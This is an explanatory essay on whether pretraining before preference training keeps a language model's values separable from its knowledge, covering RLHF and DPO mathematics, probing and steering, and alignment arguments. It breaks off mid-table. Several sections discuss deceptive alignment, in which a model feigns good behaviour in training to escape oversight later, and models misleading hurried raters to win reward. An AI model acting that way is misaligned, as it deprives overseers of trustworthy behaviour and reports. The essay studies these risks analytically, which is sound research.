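# Does learning world knowledge before preferences keep a model's values separable?

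## What would it mean for a model's values to be separable from its knowledge?

Developers usually train large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. The model first learns to predict text, and in doing so learns a great deal about the world. Developers then train it on judgments about which responses are better. Because the model learns facts before preferences, it might keep the two separate, so that an engineer could read its values, locate them in the network, or change them without altering its knowledge. Experiments could test whether the order of training has this effect, but only once "separate" has a definite meaning.

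### The two stages of training

The first stage is pretraining. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every token that might come next. They then adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, according to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). Developers don't ask the model for an opinion at this stage, but the text is full of opinions, and to predict the next line of a letter of complaint, the model needs some grasp of what the writer objects to.

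Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which is built on the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models have learned who was president, but they use that knowledge differently.

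Post-training is everything that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins by training the model to imitate good answers. Preference training follows, classically through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or now often other AI models, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One response talks about the Apollo program and a lunar descent, and the other about people who built a special rocket and came home safely. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such comparisons to give the preferred response a higher score. Then the assistant writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the assistant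 drifts from a copy saved before this step, so the training balances improving behaviour against staying close to what the model already knows.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same formula but needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, measuring both probabilities against those of the saved copy. Recent recipes add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and Lambert describes computing power shifting towards this stage. A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant therefore measures more than the effect of preference training.

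### Knowing what a miser wants

To continue a scene in which a miser meets a beggar, a model has to predict that the miser gives nothing. It can do this well, and even explain why refusing seems sensible to him, without any tendency to hoard when a user asks it to plan a charity's budget. What it has learned about misers is part of its knowledge of values, which is world knowledge about what people consider good, right or desirable. Its own preferences are the dispositions and internal representations that guide its choices. The old fear that a machine might understand human wishes perfectly and not act on them is about the gap between its knowledge of values and its preferences.

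*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between evaluative and descriptive representations inside the network. An evaluative representation encodes how good or bad something is from the model's standpoint in the situation at hand, while a descriptive one encodes what the thing is like. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, and representing it as cold is descriptive. By this definition, "most children like ice cream" is also descriptive, even though it is about liking. The two are easy to confuse, because a model whose internal states distinguish kind acts from cruel ones may have learned only how people use the words "kind" and "cruel".

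Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, preferences belong to whichever persona is producing the words, and a model's "own" preferences are primarily those of the Assistant, the persona that appears by default after post-training.

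Some of the gap between knowing and choosing shows up in models' behavior. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and a set of requests for advice, drawn from Reddit and designed to elicit ten basic human values. The values the models reported correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with the values their choices expressed. The correlation was 0.4 for 55 human participants, so the mismatch is not unique to models, and two noisy measures of the same thing would also correlate weakly. The result is still a good reason not to treat a questionnaire as a record of what guides a model's choices.

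In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) defines values as systematic preferences, or criteria that consistently rank some options above others. He argues that models absorb values from human text together with knowledge, because intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant. A system with many facts but no sense of what matters would have endless possibilities to search through, a difficulty known as the frame problem. This argument counts against viewing the base model as a store of neutral facts. The miser example still holds, though, because a model whose sense of relevance is good enough to predict the miser's choices may still make different choices when it speaks as the assistant.

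### Reading and changing what goes on inside

As a model runs, it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token after each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the parts of the network as working on a shared stream. Each part reads the running total, computes something from it and adds the result. Many properties correspond to a direction in the space of activations. For example, the further an activation lies along the refusal direction, the more likely the model is to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts but not others.

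A probe is a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks, and they turned its choices into a score for each task. They then trained a probe that predicted the scores of unseen tasks with a correlation of about 0.87.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Gilg and colleagues added their probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The model's chance of choosing a task rose from about 1% when they steered most strongly against it to about 99% when they steered most strongly toward it.

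Activation patching copies activations from one run or model into another to find which activations cause a behaviour. Gilg and colleagues used it and found that the token closing the user's turn plays an important causal part in the choice, mostly in the middle layers.

A probe alone is evidence only that a property can be read from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. Steering and patching give evidence about causes, but steering along one direction may change several things at once.

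### Three senses of separable

Values and knowledge are separable in representation if the model encodes them along independent directions, so that moving along one doesn't change the reading along the other. They are separable in location if the model stores them in different parts of its weights, such as different layers. They are separable under intervention if somebody can change one without changing the other. Separability in one sense doesn't guarantee it in another. For example, a probe may read a model's values accurately even if nobody can change those values without also changing its knowledge.

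Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Let g = (1, 0) stand for "good" and t = (0.6, 0.8) for "true". Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so they are about 53 degrees apart. Each statement's activation is the sum of two parts: g if the statement is good or −g if it is bad, and t if it is true or −t if it is false. A statement that is good but false, such as a comforting lie, gives g − t = (0.4, −0.8). A probe classifies a statement by the sign of the dot product between the activation and the probe's direction.

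| Case | Activation | Reading along g | Reading along t | Reading along t after adding 5g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, true | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| good, false | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| bad, true | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| bad, false | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | −1.6 | 1.4 |

Both probes classify all four cases correctly, but good and true are not independent, which someone who looked only at accuracy might well miss. Steering by 5g, which raises the reading along g by 5, also raises the reading along t by 5 × 0.6 = 3. This lifts both false cases above zero, so the probe for true now classifies all four cases as true.

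How much harm this does depends on how later layers read truth. A probe along (0, 1) also classifies all four cases correctly, with readings of plus or minus 0.8, and adding any multiple of g leaves those readings unchanged. Steering by 5g is therefore harmless if later layers read truth along (0, 1), but if they read it along t, the model starts to treat falsehoods as true. Both probes classify perfectly yet imply opposite effects of steering, so a successful probe does not show independence.

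The same difficulty arises in real models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a range of directions for each concept in three model families. At one end of the range is a discriminant that corrects for other variation in the activations, which for truth in the example is (0, 1). At the other is the plain difference between average activations with and without the concept, which in the example is t. The direction that detected a concept best was not the one that steered it best. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests this is likely because ordinary probes pick up patterns along directions that have little effect on later computation. Probes confined to directions with a large downstream effect steered much better and detected concepts almost as well.

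An overlap of 0.6 is large, since two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.01 or 0.02. A real model therefore has room to keep a great many properties nearly perpendicular, but it cannot keep them all exactly perpendicular if, as many researchers suppose, it encodes more properties than it has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a minimal case in which three independent concepts cannot all stay perpendicular in two dimensions, so an intervention on one inevitably affects others. Training also isn't guaranteed to place good and true in random directions. The probe that Gilg and colleagues trained only on task choices also separated true statements from false ones.

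### Why no sense implies another

An intervention can change one reading without changing the other even when their directions overlap. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to t, so a push of 6.25 along it raises the reading along g by 5 without changing the reading along t. If the network reads truth along t, values are therefore separable under intervention even though they are not separable in representation. But if the network reads truth along (0, 1), the same push lowers that reading by 3.75, and the network reads every true case as false. Designing a push that leaves truth unchanged therefore requires knowing which direction the later layers use to read it.

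The converse also fails, since experiments on real networks show that a feature can respond to only one concept and still affect others when steered. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used sentences generated with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. It broke the activations of two small models into features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. By the usual correlational measures, most features responded to only one concept. Yet steering the top feature for a concept also changed many other concepts. Averaged over features, the effect on the target was between 0.25 and 0.84 of the summed effects on unrelated concepts, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data. Steering two features together gave almost exactly the sum of their separate effects,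 so the spillover did not come from an interaction between them. Pushes along the vectors g and t likewise add up exactly, and each still changes the other's reading. The experiment used four concepts and an artificial grammar, so it does not show how large the spillover would be in a current assistant.

Separability in location differs from separability in direction. Since every layer writes to the shared stream, one layer can write along two perpendicular directions, and two distant layers can write along the same one. Knowing where a value is stored doesn't guarantee control over it either. Models often hold the same information in several places, as Barez and colleagues point out, so editing one of them may achieve little. The edit also changes the input to every later layer, whatever that layer stores. Conversely, a round of training could change a single preference quite cleanly through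 small adjustments to weights that also hold facts. Values would then be separable under intervention but not in location.

### Auditing values and correcting them

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that simply asking a model about its values is unlikely to reveal them. When models saw only a description of a situation, the correlation between their statements about their own behaviour and what they did was 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, it rose to 0.24, but other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, at 0.35. The models' answers seem to reflect general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

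An auditor could examine the activations instead, but overlap then becomes a practical problem. In the two-dimensional example, a bad statement scores −1.6 along g if it is false and −0.4 if it is true, so truth alone shifts the apparent value by 1.2. Scores can also depend on the active persona. Gilg and colleagues' probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower than benign ones under the default assistant but 1.15 higher under a prompt for an evil persona, a reversal that an audit of the assistant alone would have missed.

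Correcting a model's values takes more than reading them accurately. Suppose developers find that their assistant values flattery too highly. They want it to flatter less but still know that people enjoy flattery, because it needs that knowledge to write a convincing courtier or warn a user about a swindler. This requires separability under intervention. Mueller and colleagues conclude that developers can establish this only by comparing the model's outputs before and after the change.

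## Why might the order of training matter?

Most arguments about the order of training come from work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Researchers in that field wanted to know whether a model that first learns what people value is then easy to train to act accordingly. This question differs slightly from separability, but answering it requires explaining how a preference gets attached to what the model already knows. Existing explanations make different predictions about what researchers should find inside a trained model.

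### Learning a concept, then pointing to it

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) considers a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model predicts everything they do, including whatever depends on their values, so in one sense it contains those values. But a developer couldn't use it to tell another system to pursue what these people value, because a list of molecules has no entry for values. Wentworth concludes that learning human values is the easy part, since any good enough predictor of the human world will have learned them, and that the hard part is specifying which pattern in the model corresponds to those values.

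Trees pose the same problem, and neural networks seem to solve it. A molecular simulation of a forest has no entry for "tree" either, but networks that learn only to predict often have a single neuron, or a direction in their activations, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that still matters far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk makes no difference to an observer across the field, because the random motion of the air in between hides its effect. A network doesn't have the capacity to track every molecule, so it tracks the summary. He expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, with values as one part of the summary, just as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree.

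From there the argument takes three steps:

1. A model that predicts the human world well must, in some form, model what people value.
2. Because its capacity is limited, it stores this in a form that is simple to refer to, such as a direction in its activations. Wentworth gave this about a 70% chance.
3. Training on human feedback then rewards behaviour that people approve of, and the model earns the reward by using the stored values as its guide. If the values do have a simple form, he gave this a 10–20% chance.

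Multiplying the odds gives 7–14%. He put the whole path at about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long term.

The reason to expect the last step is that it lets a model learn from fewer examples. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth pointed out that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. By his rough count, a learner that considered every possible way of sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples would need 2 to the power of a million labelled examples. Babies must therefore start with some idea of what sorts of thing words tend to name.

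Suppose a learner has to sort pictures made of ten black or white squares. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such pictures, and learning an arbitrary sorting rule takes a label for every one. If the learner already knows that the rule is one of 1,000 familiar concepts, and each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels are enough. Similarly, pretraining could give a model a list of concepts that includes "what people value", and a modest amount of preference data would then identify the right one.

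Preference data record which responses raters picked, and raters are hurried, open to flattery and sometimes wrong. "What a rater would pick" is therefore another candidate for what the model learns, and it fits the data at least as well as "what people value". A model that learns it will mislead raters whenever that gets its response picked. Wentworth hoped that the data might be good enough to single out human values yet too noisy to reveal the raters' habits, but he acknowledged that it might be impossible to meet both conditions.

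Some invented numbers show how more preference data could lead a model to learn its raters' judgments instead of human values. Suppose that training favours whichever rule takes the fewest bits to write down, exceptions included. In a pretrained model, pointing to "what people value" takes 10 bits, pointing to "what a rater would pick" takes 60, and each label that breaks a rule adds another 10. If raters made three predictable mistakes, the values rule would take 10 + 3 × 10 = 40 bits, so the model would learn it. If they made eight, it would take 90, and the model would learn the raters' rule instead. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore makes things worse, because it adds more of these mistakes. Pretraining helps by shortening the description of human values, but the text also describes hurried and vain people, so it shortens the description of the raters' rule as well.

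Wentworth thought pointing was the hardest step, and he set his odds accordingly. He thought the most likely failure was that training would produce a system that only appeared to work. He later narrowed the claim about values. He is confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values are, because they vary across cultures far more than the idea of a tree does.

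If the path did work, a model's values would be only partly separable from its knowledge. Developers could retrain the assistant's preferences without changing what it knows about people, by moving the pointer and leaving the concept in place. But the assistant would choose using the same representation it uses to predict people, so altering that representation would change both its choices and its predictions.

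### Understanding the goal before having one

Deceptive alignment is a training failure in which a model has a goal other than the intended one, realises that it is in training, and behaves well so that it can escape oversight later and pursue its own goal. For this it needs a goal, a time horizon long enough to make waiting worthwhile, an understanding of what the developers want, and an awareness of its own situation. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023), David Wheaton argued that the danger depends on which of these comes first.

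An agent trained on reward from the start may learn a rough substitute for the intended goal before it can understand the intended one. By the time it understands its developers, it would already have a different goal and a reason to pretend to share theirs. Pretraining reverses the order by first teaching the model what following instructions and behaving ethically mean. Wheaton expects no long-term goals to come from pretraining, because text prediction doesn't reward a model for sacrificing accuracy on the current word to gain something later. When post-training begins, the model already has a concept of the intended goal, and adopting that goal should take a smaller change than building a substitute.

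Wheaton also expects training to keep correcting a model that has started out this way. Suppose the model aims at its own flawed idea of following instructions ethically. It can't tell that idea from the correct one, so it has nothing to hide, and every example where the flaw lowers its reward pushes the idea closer to what the developers meant. But a model that aims to make paperclips has separate concepts for its own goal and the developers' goal. It can learn more and more about what the developers want, and act on it for show, while still pursuing its own goal.

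In the safe case, a model's values don't separate cleanly from its knowledge. Its preferences depend on its understanding of what people want, so improving that understanding changes what it prefers. A model that only wants to make paperclips, by contrast, has a goal that is independent of its knowledge of human values. Separability would help an auditor, but a deceptive model also needs some separation between its own goal and its knowledge of what people want.

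Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%, which seems too confident for an argument with this many assumptions. He set aside models that pursue reward directly, so the problem of imperfect raters remains. The argument also covers only areas with plenty of pretraining data, which may leave out robotics. And it fits the first round of post-training better than later ones, because a model carries the preferences it acquired in one round into the next. If the developers have changed their aims between rounds, the model already has an old goal when it starts training on the new one.

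### Knowing what people want and not caring

An old reply to arguments of this kind is that understanding a goal doesn't make anyone want it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes gives the example of Ahmed, who is standing in a queue for ice cream. An onlooker can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue leads to some, and that nobody minds him being there, but still won't want to join unless they already like ice cream. Working out Ahmed's thoughts and feelings doesn't give the onlooker his desires either, just as hunters can work out what their prey is thinking without wanting what it wants.

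Alignment researchers know this reply by the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care". It is correct, but Wentworth and Wheaton both rely on a later stage of training to make the model care. The reply does rule out treating a model's knowledge of values as evidence of its preferences. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) discusses a dispute over whether GPT-4 should make pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, more hopeful, given that it seems to follow directions and act within moral constraints fairly well. Barnett stressed that he was not accusing them of having thought that AI wouldn't understand human values. Good behaviour is better evidence of a model's preferences than good understanding, although a model behaving well for show would produce the same evidence.

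In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that if a model has human-like concepts of helpfulness and honesty very early in training, those concepts are more likely to end up structuring its motivations. By contrast, natural selection could not have made early humans directly want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Carlsmith accepts that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, and only experiments could show how much the order of training matters.

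### Concepts that may not match

Pointing a model's values at a concept also requires the model to have that concept. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, to this requirement. He understood Yudkowsky to expect that AI systems will think in concepts alien to ours. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the system. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would instead care about its own version of "human", and might replace people with something that fits that version but takes fewer resources. Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

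In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when a concept's boundaries depend on the thinker's internal workings. For example, an AI with nothing like effort might have no notion of "easy to understand". He counts human values among these reflective concepts.

The worry seems weaker for a language model than for AI in general, because the text it learns to predict often describes human effort, boredom and delight. To predict which chapter of a textbook students will complain about, the model needs some concept of what people find easy. But that concept is about people, and the model won't necessarily use it to evaluate its own options.

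A model can predict well without representing concepts in a form people can read. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth noted that a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and perform perfectly even though its internals look like noise. He expects training to favour more natural solutions because they keep working when the data changes slightly. He also described a test for whether a word has a natural abstraction behind it. If it doesn't, people who use the word keep confusing one another because nobody has quite the same concept. "Tree" clearly passes this test, but "fair" might not.

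Even if an AI's concepts matched ours perfectly, training would still have to point the AI at the right ones. Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth lay there. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect current training methods to robustly point an AI in the direction its builders intend. So the two largely agree about the step that *Alignment By Default* had rated least likely.

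### Pretraining as a source of behaviour

All of this assumes that pretraining supplies knowledge and that preferences come later, a division Byrnes rejects for language models. When a person watches Ahmed, the brain uses one process to predict what he will do and another to control the person's own muscles. Pretraining doesn't separate prediction from action in this way. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a". A text predictor imitates whenever it writes, so it doesn't need a desire to imitate anyone. It also picks up human-like desires, habits and beliefs, because these underlie the behaviour that the text records.

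*Foom & Doom 2* gives a partly made-up example of how much pretraining contributes. The chance that a model outputs a correct proof of some difficult theorem might be 1 in 10⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining doubles the chance about 156 times, RLHF about 3 times and the last stage about 5 times, so pretraining accounts for roughly 95% of the doublings. Byrnes concludes that post-training mostly favours some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others. But his example concerns a skill, and the proportions could be quite different for values.

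If he is right, a base model is not value-free, but it has no single set of preferences. It will write both a miser and a beggar in character, and pretraining doesn't settle which of them it should be. This is a bigger problem for Wheaton than for Wentworth. Wheaton can answer that a model may understand scheming without scheming. But a model that can write a convincing schemer can also produce a schemer's next move, so it may already have the ingredients of deception when post-training begins.

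Byrnes is not very worried about this for assistants whose behaviour comes mainly from human text. Kind behaviour in text is seldom a trap, so kind behaviour learned from text should seldom be one either. RLHF leaves the proportion of feigned kindness about the same, because raters can't tell it from sincere kindness and reward both. He worries more about training that selects for success by any means, and he warned that as such training grows, imitation might stop being the main source of behaviour. Lambert's account of computing power moving towards checkable problems suggests this is already happening.

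### What each view predicts

None of these writers drew up a list of tests, but their arguments imply different answers to questions that experiments can address.

| Question | Preference training points to a stored concept | The model's concepts don't match ours | Pretraining already supplies behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do base models have value concepts? | Yes, in a simple form | Patchy for values, better for physical things | Yes, and they already shape what characters do |
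| How large are the changes from preference training? | Small and local | Larger, to build what is missing | Small, but possibly spread out |
| Do good and true have separate encodings? | Yes, because predicting people takes both | No clear prediction | Only as far as human text keeps them apart |
| Does changing preferences have side effects? | Few on world knowledge | Many, and hard to foresee | Traits that go together in people change together |
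| Does staged training differ from mixed training? | Yes, if goals would otherwise form too early | Not much | Depends more on the share of imitation |

Finding value concepts in a base model would be evidence against a severe mismatch but would show little else, since a model that understood values without caring about them would have those concepts too. The size of the changes from preference training is also a weak test, because the changes could be small whether training moves a pointer, favours one pretrained pattern over another, or teaches the model little more than a style of answering. The last is roughly what post-training does according to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

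It is harder to predict whether a model will encode "good" and "true" separately. A model needs to distinguish them to follow a character who believes a comforting lie. But people also praise honesty and condemn falsehood, so some overlap would be unsurprising even in a model with excellent concepts of both. Separate encodings also wouldn't show whether the model's own preferences use the same direction for "good" as its knowledge of what people call good.

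Researchers should be able to distinguish the views better by looking for side effects, especially if they test both retraining the model's preferences and changing its beliefs. If preferences point to a stored concept, retraining them should leave the model's factual knowledge unchanged, whereas changing what it believes people want should change its choices. If Byrnes is right, training an assistant to flatter less might also make it blunter or less agreeable, because those traits go together in the people whose writing it learned from.

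Wheaton's argument depends most directly on the order. If developers mixed preference training into pretraining from the first step, he would have reason to expect substitute goals to form before the model understood the intended one. Wentworth's path requires only that the model have a concept of human values by the time feedback takes effect, so mixed training with enough text might also work. For Byrnes, the order should matter less than how much of the model's behaviour comes from imitating people rather than from reward.

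## Does the training objective itself split knowledge from preference?

The case for separability has so far rested on guesses about what is easy for a network to learn. The mathematics of preference training seems to offer a firmer basis, because the ideal result is a product of two factors, one from the model before preference training and one from the reward. Researchers have transferred the second factor from one model to another. However, this doesn't show that the network separates knowledge (the first factor) from preference (the second), because many different pairs of factors produce the same behaviour and none of them describes the inside of a network.

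### Solving the training problem

In RLHF, developers want high-scoring answers from a model that stays close to its saved copy. For a prompt x, they look for the probabilities π(y|x) over possible answers y that maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and the reference model π_ref is the saved copy. The KL divergence measures how far the new model π has drifted from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the new model generates, and it is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift.

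Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derive the solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

No other distribution does better than π*, because the objective, with both terms under one average, equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Training can't change β log Z(x), since Z(x) depends only on the reference model, the reward and β. The KL divergence is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so any difference between them lowers the objective.

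Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | New probability | Log of new ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The products add up to Z = 2.79. Training moves answer C from least likely to most likely. With β = 10 the penalty dominates, and the probabilities only move to 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. With no penalty, the best strategy is to give answer C every time.

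### Preference as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The reference model supplies the prior over texts, and exp(r/β) acts as the evidence. In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r/β) equals that probability, so the formula gives the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

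In the three-answer example, subtracting 2 from every reward turns exp(r) into 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which could be the chances that a rater finds each answer acceptable. Bayes' rule then gives the same probabilities as before: 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

This reading fits the idea that pretraining supplies knowledge and preference training merely conditions on what people like. But it describes an ideal result, and a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that RLHF approaches the Bayesian answer only as training converges, and that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

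### Recovering a reward from two models

DPO runs the formula backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Anyone who has both models and knows β can therefore calculate the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. In the table, the log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and adding log Z = 1.03 restores the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. DPO can ignore the constant because it assumes that a rater's choice between two answers depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the difference is 1, the rater picks the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time. So the log-ratios can replace a separate reward model.

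The missing constant matters more to an auditor. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produce exactly the same model as rewards of 100, 101 and 102. The log-ratios rank the answers to one prompt, but an auditor can't use them to tell whether all of those answers have high rewards or none do, or to compare answers to different prompts.

A high log-ratio also doesn't mean that the model will give the answer. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, its log-ratio is 2.3, higher than any in the table, but the model still almost never gives it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show this with the task of finding a round trip that visits every point of a graph once. Their model's log-ratios distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on unseen graphs, yet the model didn't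 produce a single correct route. They also found that rewards based on log-ratios depend heavily on exact wording. Raising the reward of one answer can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it, which is a problem for inferring a model's values from these rewards.

### The same behaviour from a different split

Suppose another developer starts with a reference model that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and trains it with a reward of 0 for everything. Since exp(0) = 1, training changes nothing, and the finished model behaves exactly like the first one. A reference model that gives all three answers equal probability would also reach these probabilities if trained with rewards of 0, 0.49 and 1.08.

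Suppose two developers train equally kind assistants. The first pretrains on ordinary web text and then hires raters who prefer kind answers. The second removes unkind text before pretraining, so preference training has nothing to correct. An auditor who took the log-ratio between each assistant and its reference model to be the assistant's values would conclude that only the first assistant values kindness. The log-ratio measures what preference training added. Any values the reference model already had are in the other factor, the reference model's own probabilities.

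The formula fits a pair of models equally well whether or not one was made by rewarding the other. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence suggesting that base models already hold some preferences. The researchers also calculated the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B assistant into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B assistant, although neither model descends from the other. Raw log-ratios gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would write, so they weighted each score by the token's average probability in the two models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark.

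Both factors mix knowledge with preference. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about it but not to assert it in half of its answers. A reference model that imitates people well might assert it that often, so its probabilities mix what is true with what people believe and like to say. The reward also carries knowledge, because raters usually prefer correct answers, and rewarding those can teach a model facts.

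### What behaviour leaves open

The same difficulty arises with people. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer who knew everything a person would do could work out what that person wants. They modelled the person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. They proved that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

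Some of the fitting pairs are absurd. One planner ignores the reward and does whatever the person does, so it fits even with a reward of zero everywhere. Another always seeks the most immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A third seeks the least reward, and its rewards are the second planner's with the signs reversed.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. The absurd pairs are among the shortest to describe, and reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to a description, so simplicity can't distinguish wanting something from dreading it. A reasonable account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to include detailed biases, such as irrelevant numbers affecting what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They conclude that an observer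 needs assumptions about what counts as rational, which behaviour alone can't supply.

The model with the flat reward closely resembles the planner that ignores reward, since none of its behaviour comes from the reward. The KL formula is also an assumption about the planner. Once an auditor fixes the reference model and β, the rewards are determined up to a constant, but a different reference model gives different rewards. Developers have an advantage over someone watching a person, because they know which model the training started from. They can therefore tell what training added, but this gives them no reason to think that the model had no values at the start.

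### Carrying the reward to a larger model

If the log-ratio captured a preference that didn't depend on a model's knowledge, it should work when combined with a different model's knowledge. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues tested this in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023). They multiplied a large base model's probabilities by the ratio of a small tuned model's probabilities to those of its own base model, a method they called emulated fine-tuning. With the same rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a larger model that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the combined probabilities after normalization are 0.03, 0.72 and 0.25. Answer C still has the highest reward, but B remains the most likely because the larger model gave it a much higher probability.

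In one of their examples, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model names a place, but the wrong one. The large base model gives the right city a higher probability than the wrong one, but it also gives a high probability to his year of birth. The ratio from the small models is higher for places than for years, so combining it with the large model's probabilities produces the right city.

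Mitchell and colleagues tried this on three families of models, applying the formula token by token as an approximation and using GPT-4 to judge the answers. A larger base model mostly improved factual accuracy, while tuning at a larger scale mostly improved helpfulness. Combining a large base model with small-scale tuning gave nearly 70% of the accuracy gain of a large tuned model. The judging was rough, since GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error, though GPT-4 was usually right when they disagreed.

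Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same equation on Meta's Llama 2 models and called it proxy tuning. They took the change that tuning made in a 7B model and added it to the 70B base model. For the coding test, the tuned model was one Meta had trained further on code.

| Test (%) | Tuned 7B | Base 70B | Combination | Tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
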